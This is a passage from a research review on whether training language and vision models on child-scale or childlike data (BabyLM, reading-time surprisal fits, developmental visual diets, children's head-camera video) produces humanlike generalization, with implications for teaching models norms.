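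Children may not need child-directed speech either. Bazin and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, whose children hear very little of it. If those children learn language by overhearing adults, there is less reason to expect that training on simplified speech would make a model generalize like a person.

Putting the training text in a childlike order, with the easiest material first, has not consistently raised scores either, in the first BabyLM round or later. Many entrants have tried it, sorting the text by sentence length, variety of words or complexity of grammar.

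Choosing training text based on the model's current state has worked better. Some entrants chose text that had a large effect on the model's predictions, or text that the model predicted poorly. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the benefit came from grouping similar examples together rather than from moving from easy to hard, though some small models did benefit from training on simplified text before ordinary text. But a curriculum based on a network's predictions has little to do with how parents talk to children.

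### Questions that young children get right

The networks in *How poor is the stimulus?* show how little we can learn about generalization from a good grammar score. Most of them scored above 90 percent on most parts of the Zorro grammar test. The researchers then gave them six ways of turning a sentence like "The dog who has seen a boy did try" into a question. The networks chose the correct kind, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", second-least often. They most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which copies the first helping verb to the front and drops the one in the main clause.

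In 2023 it was possible to blame this failure on the narrow range of text, since those networks had seen nothing but child-directed speech. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, used a broader mixture of conversations, subtitles, stories and simple articles. They tested four areas of grammar in which linguists have argued that children know more than their input could have taught them. A model had to prefer the correct sentence to a similar incorrect one, as in BLiMP. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models:

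| Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence | Childlike text, 10 million words | Childlike text, 100 million | Wikipedia, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? | 55.0 | 51.9 | 60.4 |
| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 67.9 | 81.5 | 77.5 |
| The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 53.4 | 73.1 | 60.7 |
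| When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? | 64.9 | 92.1 | 65.7 |

On three of the four, the models did better when trained on the larger childlike corpus than on the smaller one, and at 100 million words they did better with childlike text than with Wikipedia. These results look like good evidence that the kind of data matters, although the rarity of "wanna" in Wikipedia explains the result for that word. The childlike corpora also differed in more than size, since the larger was mostly written text and the smaller was about three-quarters transcribed speech.

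The models scored close to chance on questions after training on 10 million words and did no better after 100 million, although children reliably apply the right rule before they turn five. An older type of network got worse with more childlike text and ended up below chance. Yang and colleagues write that childlike text also worked better than Wikipedia for questions, but the accuracies they report are higher for Wikipedia at every dataset size and for both types of network.

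They also tried removing every sentence that directly supported the right rule about questions, about one sentence in 450. This made little difference. With 10 million words, the transformers scored 55.7 percent without those sentences and 55.0 percent with them. In the earlier calculation about question rules, each such sentence doubled a learner's odds in favor of the right rule, so even a learner biased toward the wrong rule would eventually adopt the right one. These networks had thousands of such sentences but hardly seem to have learned from them.

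Yang and colleagues tried three ways of giving a small network more humanlike biases before or during its training on 10 million words:

- They trained it first on strings of nested brackets, so that it would get used to looking for structure within structure.
- They had it pay more attention to words that were close together in the grammar of a sentence.
- They limited how far back it could look at the start of training and gradually relaxed the limit, to imitate a child's growing memory.

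These changes improved the networks' grammar overall, but none of them consistently helped with the four areas in the table. Evidently, a bias toward structure can be useful without being the same as the one children have.

With enough data, models do get these sentences right. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored above 90 percent on every part of the test, including the questions. It is also much larger and had much more training of every kind, so data alone may not explain its scores. Still, the models trained on the most childlike data matched children's judgments least on the question rule.

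This seems to conflict with Mueller and Linzen's finding, in the last section, that child-directed speech made a model more likely to learn the right rule about questions. But they tested which rule a model learned from ambiguous examples, whereas Yang and colleagues tested which sentences it rated as more probable after pretraining. A model might not consistently rate either form of a sentence as more probable, yet still be inclined to learn the right rule when trained on examples. For teaching values, that inclination matters more, and most BabyLM tests don't measure it.

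### Learning from a teacher

Children may also learn things by talking with people that they couldn't learn from a transcript. Askari and colleagues, in a study described by Charpentier and colleagues, tested whether BabyLM models could detect when a speaker broke the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but still did much worse than children. The models were worst at identifying whether a speaker had given the right amount of information.

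In 2025 the challenge had a separate track for models that learned by interacting with a larger model. The organizers' own entry worked like this:

1. The student model read the beginning of a text and wrote a continuation.
2. The teacher, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rewrote the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant.
3. The student trained on the corrected text.
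4. It then trained to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

They repeated this for 20 rounds with different parts of the corpus. The student scored 20.4 on human-likeness, compared with 17.1 for GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way on 100 million words, but it averaged slightly lower on the language tasks (54.1 compared with 55.4). The winning entry, BLM, did about as well as the organizers' model. BLM's student wrote stories, and the teacher graded them for readability, coherence and creativity. Fewer than a million words of this practice made the stories more coherent and helped the student keep track of where things were.

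No entry in the interaction track beat the best models trained only on reading text, and in 2026 the organizers merged the track into the main competition. This is only weak evidence against interaction, because the scores mostly measured grammar and knowledge. In another experiment that Charpentier and colleagues describe, training on pairs of better and worse replies from conversations between children and caregivers made a model better at choosing suitable replies but didn't change its scores for grammar and world knowledge. Choosing a suitable reply is probably closer to following a norm than using correct grammar is.

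The teacher models also make these experiments less childlike than they appear. The student might be trained on only 100 million words, but Llama had already been trained on trillions, and its corrections passed on some of what it had learned. Parents also bring knowledge to conversations with their children, but they acquired it from a human amount of language.

### The 2026 round

The fourth round no longer includes the made-up words. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, an entrant's paper, lists only reading times and the order of word learning under human-likeness, so the new scores aren't comparable with those from 2025.

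The current tests give entrants little reason to make their models humanlike, because human-likeness counts for only two-ninths of the overall score. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as it stood on September 8, 2026. The paper's own model was first, with 53.15 on the language tasks and 4.10 on human-likeness. Of the ten models listed, the one with the best language score (53.59) had the worst human-likeness score (−3.72).

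In the 100-million-word track, the order in which the organizers' GPT-2 learned words had a correlation of about −0.12 with the order in which children learn them, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). This means the model tended slightly to learn later the words that children learn earlier.

The most successful entrants have been moving away from childlike text. An autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the model at the top of the 10-million-word leaderboard, partly by adding compact restatements of passages in the corpus. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that was then leading a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. Edman and Fraser had a large language model summarize the English corpus and translate it into the other two languages. Together with a larger network and a vocabulary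 of single characters, this raised their score by 11 points over the model they started from. They also note that earlier entrants found that some of the data typical of childhood lowered scores on the standard tests.

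## Do smaller data budgets give a better fit to human reading?

People slow down slightly at words they don't expect, so researchers can use reading times on any ordinary text to compare a language model's predictions with readers' expectations. These comparisons have produced the best-known evidence that more training can make a model less like people. Wilcox and colleagues use this evidence to argue that psychologists need models trained on a human amount of language. If more training also made models generalize less like people, limiting their data to the amount a child receives would look more attractive for teaching values.

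### From surprisal to reading time

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context:

$$s(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

Suppose a model is given "The children went outside to" and assigns "play" a probability of 1/4 and "argue" a probability of 1/64. Since $4 = 2^2$ and $64 = 2^6$, the surprisal is 2 bits for "play" and 6 bits for "argue". According to surprisal theory, words with higher surprisal take more effort to read, and in the simplest version each bit adds the same amount of reading time. If each bit added 4 milliseconds (a made-up figure), people would spend 16 milliseconds longer on "argue" than on "play", other things being equal.

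The theory is about the reader's own expectations, which nobody can observe directly. As *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains, researchers use trained language models as stand-ins for them. They measure how good a stand-in is in four steps:

1. People read a text while an eye tracker records how long they look at each word, or they press a button to reveal the words one at a time.
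2. The researchers fit a regression that predicts these times from simple facts such as a word's length and its position in the sentence.
3. They add the model's surprisal for each word and fit the regression again.
4. They calculate how much better the second regression predicts the times:

$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprisal}} - LL_{\text{without surprisal}}$$

$LL$ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a regression assigns to the observed reading times. A larger gain means the model's surprisal is more useful for predicting where readers slow down.

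The regression estimates how many milliseconds of reading time each bit of surprisal adds. If one model's surprisals were all half as large as another's, the regression would double the time per bit and both models would fit equally well. The measure therefore depends on which words are more surprising than others, and is weak evidence of whether a model is as confident as people are.

### When better models began to fit worse

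For several years, the models that best predicted the next word also best predicted reading times. Goodkind and Bicknell reported this in 2018, and later studies of English mostly agreed. *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (2021) reports an early exception in Japanese, where better next-word prediction went with a better fit to reading times among the weakest models but a worse fit among the stronger ones.

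Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, then found the same reversal in English. They tested 17 models from three families, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people reading ten short stories and ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets of texts, the smallest model fitted best, and the fit got worse as the models got larger.

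This didn't show that training data was the cause. OPT models fitted human reading better than GPT-2 models of similar size, although OPT had trained on roughly 180 billion tokens and GPT-2 on 15 billion. To separate the effects of size and data, Oh and Schuler used Pythia, a family of models that all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Pythia's developers also published copies of the models saved at many points during training.

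In their second paper, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best with About Two Billion...* (2023), Oh and Schuler tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Most fitted human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and at that point larger models fitted no worse than smaller ones. By the end of training, all the models predicted text better, but the larger a model was, the worse it fitted reading times. Oh and Schuler also trained even smaller networks, and the smallest of these never fitted as well as somewhat larger ones.

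### Is two billion tokens a small budget?

Two billion tokens is tiny by the standards of AI companies, but it is 20 times the larger BabyLM budget. Even a child who hears a lot of language would need nearly 300 years to hear two billion words. The readers in these experiments were adults, but the average college-age person has encountered less than a fifth of that amount.

Cutting Pythia's training to a child's budget would also have made its fit to human reading worse. Pythia trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so it would have reached 100 million after 48 steps. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data...* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) reports that the models mainly learned to predict common words up to step 256.

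Training designed for a small corpus would use smaller steps and repeat the data, so the model's best point could come earlier. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, trained versions of GPT-2 with only one or two layers on web text and found turning points as early as about 64 million tokens, which is within a child's budget. The timing also depended on how many tokens the model processed at each step, a technical setting with no obvious counterpart in childhood. Two billion tokens is therefore probably not a special number.

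### Elvis Presley

One explanation for the reversal is that heavily trained models predict rare words better than any person could. Oh and Schuler found that the larger models fit reading times worst mainly on nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a language model can give "Presley" a probability close to one, so the word's surprisal is close to zero. But people take longer to read names than ordinary nouns. On most of these groups of words, the largest model's surprisal averaged more than 2 bits lower than the smallest model's, so it typically gave the right word over four times the probability.

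Oh and colleagues followed this up with four sets of English reading times. They sorted the words into five groups by how common they were and found that the reversal was strongest for the rarest fifth. In copies of Pythia saved during training, learning to predict rare words improved the fit for the first two billion tokens or so, since people know many of those words too. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting rare words, and the regressions increasingly underestimated how long people took to read them.

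The larger models also made more use of distant context. When the researchers limited the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, surprisal for rare words rose most in the larger models. Such a model can still use a detail from two pages ago that a human reader may well have forgotten.

If this is the whole explanation, a heavily trained model may have much the same inductive bias as people but differ from them because of what it knows and remembers. Someone who had read 300 billion tokens and remembered them all might not slow down at "Presley" either. A smaller data budget would make a model more like a human reader by keeping it ignorant of the same things, but someone teaching it a norm wants a different kind of resemblance.

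### A change during training

Aoyama and Wilcox link the reversal to a fairly sudden change early in training, when specialized attention heads appear. An attention head is part of the network that determines which earlier words affect the next prediction. Some of these heads learn to copy from earlier text. If "Mayor Okafor" has already appeared, such a head makes "Okafor" more probable when "Mayor" comes up again. Others learn to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object.

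On three of the four sets of reading times, the fit peaked at about the time these heads appeared, even though they appeared at very different points for different models. To test whether the heads caused the decline, Aoyama and Wilcox first switched them off one at a time in trained models. The results varied between models, and none remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

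They then trained small models with a penalty against forming the heads. Penalizing the grammatical heads generally led to a better fit at the end of training, while penalizing the copying heads had mixed effects. In many cases the decline became smaller but did not disappear. This is some evidence that the change in training matters, but the researchers call their results on the cause somewhat inconclusive.

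The penalty on the grammatical heads also lowered the models' scores on BLiMP, the grammar test from the BabyLM Challenge, and the stronger penalty lowered them further. The models' surprisal matched reading times better, but the models were worse at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, which people do very well. So making a model more humanlike on reading times can make it less humanlike in other ways.

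### Do readers follow simple word sequences?

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect how often short sequences of words occur. A two-word model, for example, bases the probability of "butter" after "peanut" on how often "butter" follows "peanut", and ignores everything before "peanut". In line with this, *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) had reported that models fit human reading better when they see less of the preceding text.

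Michaelov and Levy calculated surprisal from sequences of one to five words, using collections of text that ranged from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. Surprisal based on single words and two-word sequences predicted most measures of reading time best, and longer sequences did progressively worse. Using more text did not worsen the fit for single words or two-word sequences, which is hard to explain if large amounts of data are enough by themselves to make the fit worse.

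They then compared saved copies of models from three families, using eye movements from people who read short passages or a novel. The more closely a saved copy's surprisal matched the two-word counts, the better it predicted how long people looked at a word before moving on, with a correlation of 0.97 or higher for every family and both sets of readers. But both quantities rise early in training and then fall, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

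The timing of eye movements makes the idea plausible. People usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds before moving on. The N400, a brain signal linked to retrieving a word's meaning, comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after they first see the word. The eyes therefore often have to move before the reader has fully combined a word with the words before it, and a quick expectation based on the last word or two might be all that is available in time.

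Michaelov and Levy think there is more to understanding language than this. They cite research in which better language models predicted the N400 brain response more accurately but reading times less accurately. So whether more training makes a model less like people depends partly on which human response researchers measure.

### Inside the larger models

Heavily trained models may still contain the expectations that match a reader's. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers normally take its word probabilities from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also calculated word probabilities from the intermediate outputs of earlier layers, using 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters.

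The table shows the average gain from adding surprisal, multiplied by 1,000, for three sets of human data. Only numbers in the same row are comparable. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words can continue the sentence, so they can't move on before making sense of it.

| Human data | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper editorials, time spent looking at each word | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
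| Short stories, word-by-word reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| The same short stories, Maze task | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |

Early and middle layers best matched ordinary reading, while the last layers best matched the Maze task for the same stories. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used the best layer of each model, larger models generally fit the human data at least as well as smaller ones.

A model with 64 layers has more chances to match people by luck than a model with 12, but in models with at least a billion parameters, typically around 80 percent of the layers beat the best last-layer score in their family on ordinary reading. Larger models still did worse in some cases, including the Maze task on the short stories and several of the 13 languages tested.

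These results weaken the case for smaller data budgets. If a large model still computes humanlike expectations before its final layer, researchers can measure them there without training it on less data. The results also fit Michaelov and Levy's proposal, because surprisal from early layers resembled two-word counts most closely.

### A detective novel in Chinese

The reversal also depends on what people are reading. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) compares five models with the eye movements of people reading a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. The researchers trained the models, which have between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese. The table gives the average gain late in training for the total time people spent on each word.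 As before, the gains are comparable only within a row. The last column, calculated from the number of training steps, shows when the largest model fitted best.

| Text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion | Tokens at the largest model's best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 | 13.5 billion |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 | 2.5 billion |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 | 0.17 billion |

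The best data budget for the same network therefore ranged from 170 million tokens, not far above the amount a child encounters, to 13.5 billion. The exact peak for the novel means little, since the fit had nearly levelled off by 4 billion tokens. Between its best point and the end of training, the largest model lost 85 percent of its gain in fit on the encyclopedia-style passages and 3 percent on the novel.

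Genre is an obvious possible explanation, but Zhu and colleagues had only one work of fiction, so they couldn't separate the effect of genre from that dataset's other differences. English results also count against a simple genre effect. Oh and colleagues, whose data included people reading Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, the novel that the Chinese participants read in translation, found that larger models fitted worse. The ten short stories in Oh and Schuler's experiments are narratives too. Zhu and colleagues also considered whether people skim factual text, which would weaken the link between surprisal and reading time, but participants read the encyclopedia-style passages most slowly.

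The Chinese results also limit what word-sequence counts can explain. As training continued, the largest model's surprisal moved away from three-word counts equally on the novel and the news reports. Yet its fit to human reading fell 24 percent from its peak on the news and only 3 percent on the novel. Moving away from simple counts evidently doesn't always harm the fit, though Zhu and colleagues took their counts from Wikipedia, which may be a poor guide to the language of detective fiction.

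### What can reading times show about values?

Reading times can show whether a model and a person find the same words unexpected moment to moment, but not which rule a learner takes from an ambiguous training set. A model could do well on either test and badly on the other, and doing well on reading times takes surprisingly little.

Two-word counts, for instance, predict reading times nearly as well as neural models do at their best. Suppose a story mentions a scooter and then continues, "She took the scooter." A model that uses only two-word counts gives "scooter" the same probability after "the" whether the scooter belongs to her or to a stranger. It can't represent ownership, so it couldn't learn the rule about borrowing from the twelve scenes, or the objection rule that competes with it. If such a model can come close to the top score, a high score is no evidence that a model has the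 concepts or preferences it needs to extend a norm as people do.

Reading research includes sentences that temporarily fit two analyses. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell", because the sentence means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes what surprisal theory predicts for such cases. If surprisal fully explains reading difficulty, the time per bit estimated from ordinary sentences should also predict the delay at "fell". In earlier studies that Oh and Schuler cite, language models predicted a much smaller delay than people showed.

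Chobey, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Can training neural language models on a curriculum with developmentally plausible data...*, tested whether training a language model on data like a child's would bring it closer to human reading behaviour. They trained a network with 125 million parameters on about 10 million tokens from the BabyLM corpus, either in random order or starting with the easier sentences. They compared its surprisal with human reading times for seven kinds of complicated sentence. Both versions were about as far from human behaviour as models trained on larger and less carefully chosen datasets. Starting with easier sentences and then training on the whole corpus in random order slightly improved the network's grammar, but not its match with human reading times.

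Even a success there would have been very weak evidence about value generalization. A reader who gets stuck at "fell" is using a grammar she already has to choose between two meanings of one sentence, whereas a learner working through the twelve scenes is choosing a rule to follow from then on. If a developer stopped pretraining early and the fit to reading times improved, that would be almost no reason to expect the model to leave the scooter alone.

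## Does a child's visual experience produce humanlike concepts?

Ordinary photographs are an ambiguous training set because a network could learn to label them by shape or by texture. A photograph of a cat, for example, shows both its outline and its fur. To find out which one a network relies on, researchers show it pictures in which the two conflict, such as an airplane with the texture of elephant skin. This test measures inductive bias directly, unlike reading times.

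The score is called shape bias, and it is the share of decisions that follow shape:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of pictures a viewer labels by shape, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number labelled by texture. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that adults score about 0.96, four-year-olds about 0.90, and standard networks typically between 0.2 and 0.4.

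Some of that gap may come from the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in these pictures also includes colour and pieces of outline. People also answered by choosing among silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows pictures in which the second object's contours are visible in the supposedly pure texture. The formula also ignores answers that match neither cue, so a network that labels nine pictures by shape, one by texture and ninety as something else would get a nearly human score of 0.9.

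### Starting with poor eyesight

Newborns see a blurry world with little contrast or colour. Lu and colleagues tested whether this poor start might help people learn to rely on shape. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade a network's training images in three ways:

- **Sharpness.** They blurred each image to match the eyesight of a person of the simulated age.
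- **Contrast.** Any image is a sum of light and dark wave patterns, some coarse and some fine. They deleted the patterns that were too weak for a person of that age to see.
- **Colour.** They mixed a grey copy of the image with the original: $I_t = (1 - S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$, where $S_t$ rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

The simulated age rose during training, so the images gradually became clearer. The test images were always sharp.

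The researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. When all the training images were sharp, its shape bias was 0.34. The strongest version of the developmental diet raised it to 0.90, which is within the human range. A gentler version raised it to 0.70, and accuracy on ordinary photographs went from 63 to 65 percent. An intermediate version raised it to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

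The diet also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, on two other image collections, and in networks that learned without labels. The architecture and objective stayed the same in each comparison, so these results are strong evidence that training data can give a network a more humanlike bias.

Measurements of infants' eyesight determined only part of the diet. Lu and colleagues also had to choose how fast the simulated child aged, how much contrast it needed at birth, and how quickly that improved. They tried 48 combinations on a collection of 280,000 images and picked three based on shape bias and accuracy. They kept the same settings for the larger collections, so the result is not just an accident of tuning. But it doesn't show that an infant's actual eyesight is the best setting, or even that it would be enough.

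### Contrast and order

Most earlier work on this idea had concentrated on blur. To see which kind of degradation mattered, Lu and colleagues trained separate networks in which only some aspects of vision developed and the rest were adult from the start. The table shows some of the results for the in-between version of the diet:

| What developed during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (sharp images throughout) | 0.34 |
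| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

They trained only one network for each condition, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.44 means little, but contrast clearly had the largest effect. They attribute this to the strongest coarse patterns in an image carrying outlines, while weak patterns mostly carry texture, so deleting the weak ones leaves a network little except shape to learn from.

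Another experiment gave the network the same degradations in random order instead of from birth to adulthood. After the first 20 months of simulated development, its shape bias was markedly lower than with the chronological order, so a developer couldn't get the full benefit by mixing some degraded images into the training set. With the chronological order, the network's shape bias was already strong at a simulated age of about 20 months. Children show a shape bias by about two years.

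The experiment tests the effects of image quality and the order in which images arrive. It doesn't reproduce what children look at or how much they see, because the photographs came from standard labelled collections. No child gets 1.5 million photographs with the correct name attached to each, and the network went through them many times.

### Shapes hidden in a landscape

A high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network can recognize shapes. Lu and colleagues also tested models on pictures in which the elements of a natural scene form a hidden shape, which people spot effortlessly. A standard ResNet-50 named the hidden shape 9 percent of the time, while the network with the strongest developmental diet did so 36 percent of the time. Every other model they tested did worse than that network, including GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which scored 15 percent.

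Training a network on pictures with swapped textures also raises shape bias, because texture no longer predicts the label. A network trained this way did well on the conflict test but named only 14 percent of the hidden shapes. The developmental diet evidently changed more than the shape bias that the conflict test measures. It also made networks more resistant to images altered slightly to fool them. Under one strong attack of this kind, accuracy was 39 percent with the diet and 11 percent without it.

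### One example of a new concept

Shape bias matters most to children when they learn words. If an adult shows a two-year-old a U-shaped wooden object and calls it a "dax", the child will usually call other U-shaped objects daxes too, even if they are made of wire or sponge. From one example, the word could refer to the object's shape, material or colour, and the child's bias leads them to choose shape. Teaching a norm from a few scenes also relies on the learner's biases to pick out the relevant features.

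Networks can learn this bias from very little data if the names in the data consistently depend on shape. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), Feinman and Lake trained small networks on artificial objects that had a shape, a colour and a texture, and assigned names by shape alone. A simple network began to extend new names by shape after seeing as few as three examples of each of four categories. The objects were far simpler than those children see. The networks would presumably have learned a colour bias just as quickly if the names had depended on colour.

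*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, compares people and machines on the same task. Each learner saw one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 characters from that alphabet. The machines had already been trained on other alphabets. They included an ordinary image-recognition network and a Bayesian program that treats a character as a series of pen strokes.

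| Learner | Errors after practising on 30 alphabets | Errors after practising on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | not applicable |
| Bayesian program | 3.3% | about 4% |
| Image network | 13.5% | about 23% |

Cutting the practice data made the network much worse but hardly affected the program, whose built-in bias reflects how people write. This is expected if built-in bias has more influence when there is less data. Later networks learn new characters better than the one in the table, so the comparison is better evidence of the role of bias than of what AI can do today.

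### Three weeks of one child's life

Researchers have put cameras on children's heads to collect video closer to what children see. The SAYCam collection contains 472 hours of video from three children, recorded for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. BabyView, a newer collection, has about 868 hours from more than 30 children.

Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child’s perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of video from one child in the SAYCam dataset. At ten waking hours a day, that is less than three weeks of experience. In the method that worked best, a network learned to produce similar representations of different views of the same video frame. The researchers then tested these representations on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognizing places and outlining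 things in a picture. For most of these tasks, they trained one extra layer on labelled examples and left the rest of the network unchanged.

On average, the networks reached about 70 percent of the performance of the same kind of network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. An untrained network reached 19 percent. Networks trained on the other two children's data reached 67 and 65 percent.

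This is impressive for three weeks of shaky video, but the child's point of view doesn't seem to have been what helped. Orhan and Lake also trained networks on 200 hours of video from adults' head cameras and 200 hours of short YouTube clips:

| Training data | Performance relative to all of ImageNet |
|---|---|
| One child's head camera, 194 hours | 70% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 66% |
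| YouTube clips of people doing things, 200 hours | 75% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 70% |

The differences in score between the videos are small compared with the uncertainty in each score. The scores also measure accuracy, not similarity to people. In one respect, the child's video seems to have made a network less humanlike, because the network attended more to backgrounds and less to objects than the one trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same problem. Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner may need to see objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate the two, and one child's home has a limited number of backgrounds.

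### Learning words from a head camera

The same recordings contain speech, so researchers can test whether a model learns what words refer to. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of one child's video and transcribed speech. One network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a transcribed utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and utterance occurred at about the same time and less alike when they didn't. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word's numbers come to resemble those for pictures of balls.

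In the main test, the model was given a word and had to pick the matching picture from four. It was right 61.6 percent of the time across 22 common categories, compared with 25 percent for guessing. OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on an enormous number of captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7 percent on the same test, partly because categories such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous in these pictures.

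Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment with automatic transcripts for all three SAYCam children and a test of 41 categories. The best models for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Adding data or changing the language network or training objective made little consistent difference. Training on about 3.5 times as much video of the first child as in the original study raised the score on the original test only to 63.2 percent.

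These tests used pictures from the child's own recordings, so the model had to recognize a ball in a familiar home. A child who knows the word can also recognize a ball in a shop. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the 2024 model, which scored 70.2 percent on 15 categories from the child's home but only 34.3 and 32.8 percent on two collections of pictures from elsewhere. The collections tested different words, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the model scored only 8 or 9 points above guessing on words from its own training data, which suggests that it had learned the look of particular things in one house more than general concepts.

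Silva and colleagues then gave the model a bias that many psychologists attribute to infants. Their version divides each frame into objects, follows them across neighbouring frames, and matches the words to one object instead of the whole scene. This helps when somebody says "basket" a moment before the basket comes into view. The score on the child's own pictures rose to 72.8 percent, but the scores on the two outside collections rose by only about one point for one and a third of a point for the other. The results come from a single training run, and a separate segmentation tool found the objects, so the model didn't learn to find them from the child's video.

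### Do the words match the pictures?

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, ran a harder test with BabyView. They trained two architectures, one similar to CLIP and one that learns to write captions, each on similar amounts of four kinds of data. Each model then had to match words and sentences to pictures, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The words were chosen to range from common to rare in that model's own training data.

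| Training data | How well words match pictures (0 to 1) | CLIP-like model | Caption-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.01 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.02 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The first column of numbers shows how much better the words fit the pictures they were paired with than random pictures. The difference is tiny in infants' recordings because people often talk about things the camera isn't showing.

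To check that poor matching can cause poor learning, Lin and colleagues shuffled the photographs' captions. The CLIP-like model's score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent with a quarter of the captions shuffled, to 61.2 percent with three quarters shuffled, and to chance with all of them shuffled. Matching therefore matters, but the score fell surprisingly little even when most captions were wrong. Speech and images in infants' recordings must match even less often than that, or the recordings must also be harder to learn from in other ways, such as blur and clutter.

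Children learn words from this kind of experience anyway. Lin and colleagues suggest that children may use cues that the models don't, such as where a speaker is looking or pointing, and the results of their own actions. If so, training the same models on more hours of video would be a slow way to make their concepts more like a child's.

Explicit teaching doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model learned from SAYCam and then practised on thousands of examples of tasks adapted from a standard assessment of infants and toddlers. It did very well on some tasks, such as matching objects by the direction they faced. But on pictures from adults' head cameras, it averaged 41 percent, compared with 32 percent for guessing. It was also close to chance at counting small groups of objects, even though it had practised this.

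### Do they expect objects to keep existing?

Physics is a good test of what a child's visual experience can teach, because infants under one year old already show some understanding of it. Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Researchers test video models in a similar way, by having the model predict what comes next in two nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible. The model passes if its predictions are further off for the impossible one.

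Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a video model called V-JEPA on SAYCam. The model learns by predicting an abstract description of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. On IntPhys2, a test with realistic scenes and sometimes a moving camera, it got 50 percent right, the same as guessing, while people get 96 percent.

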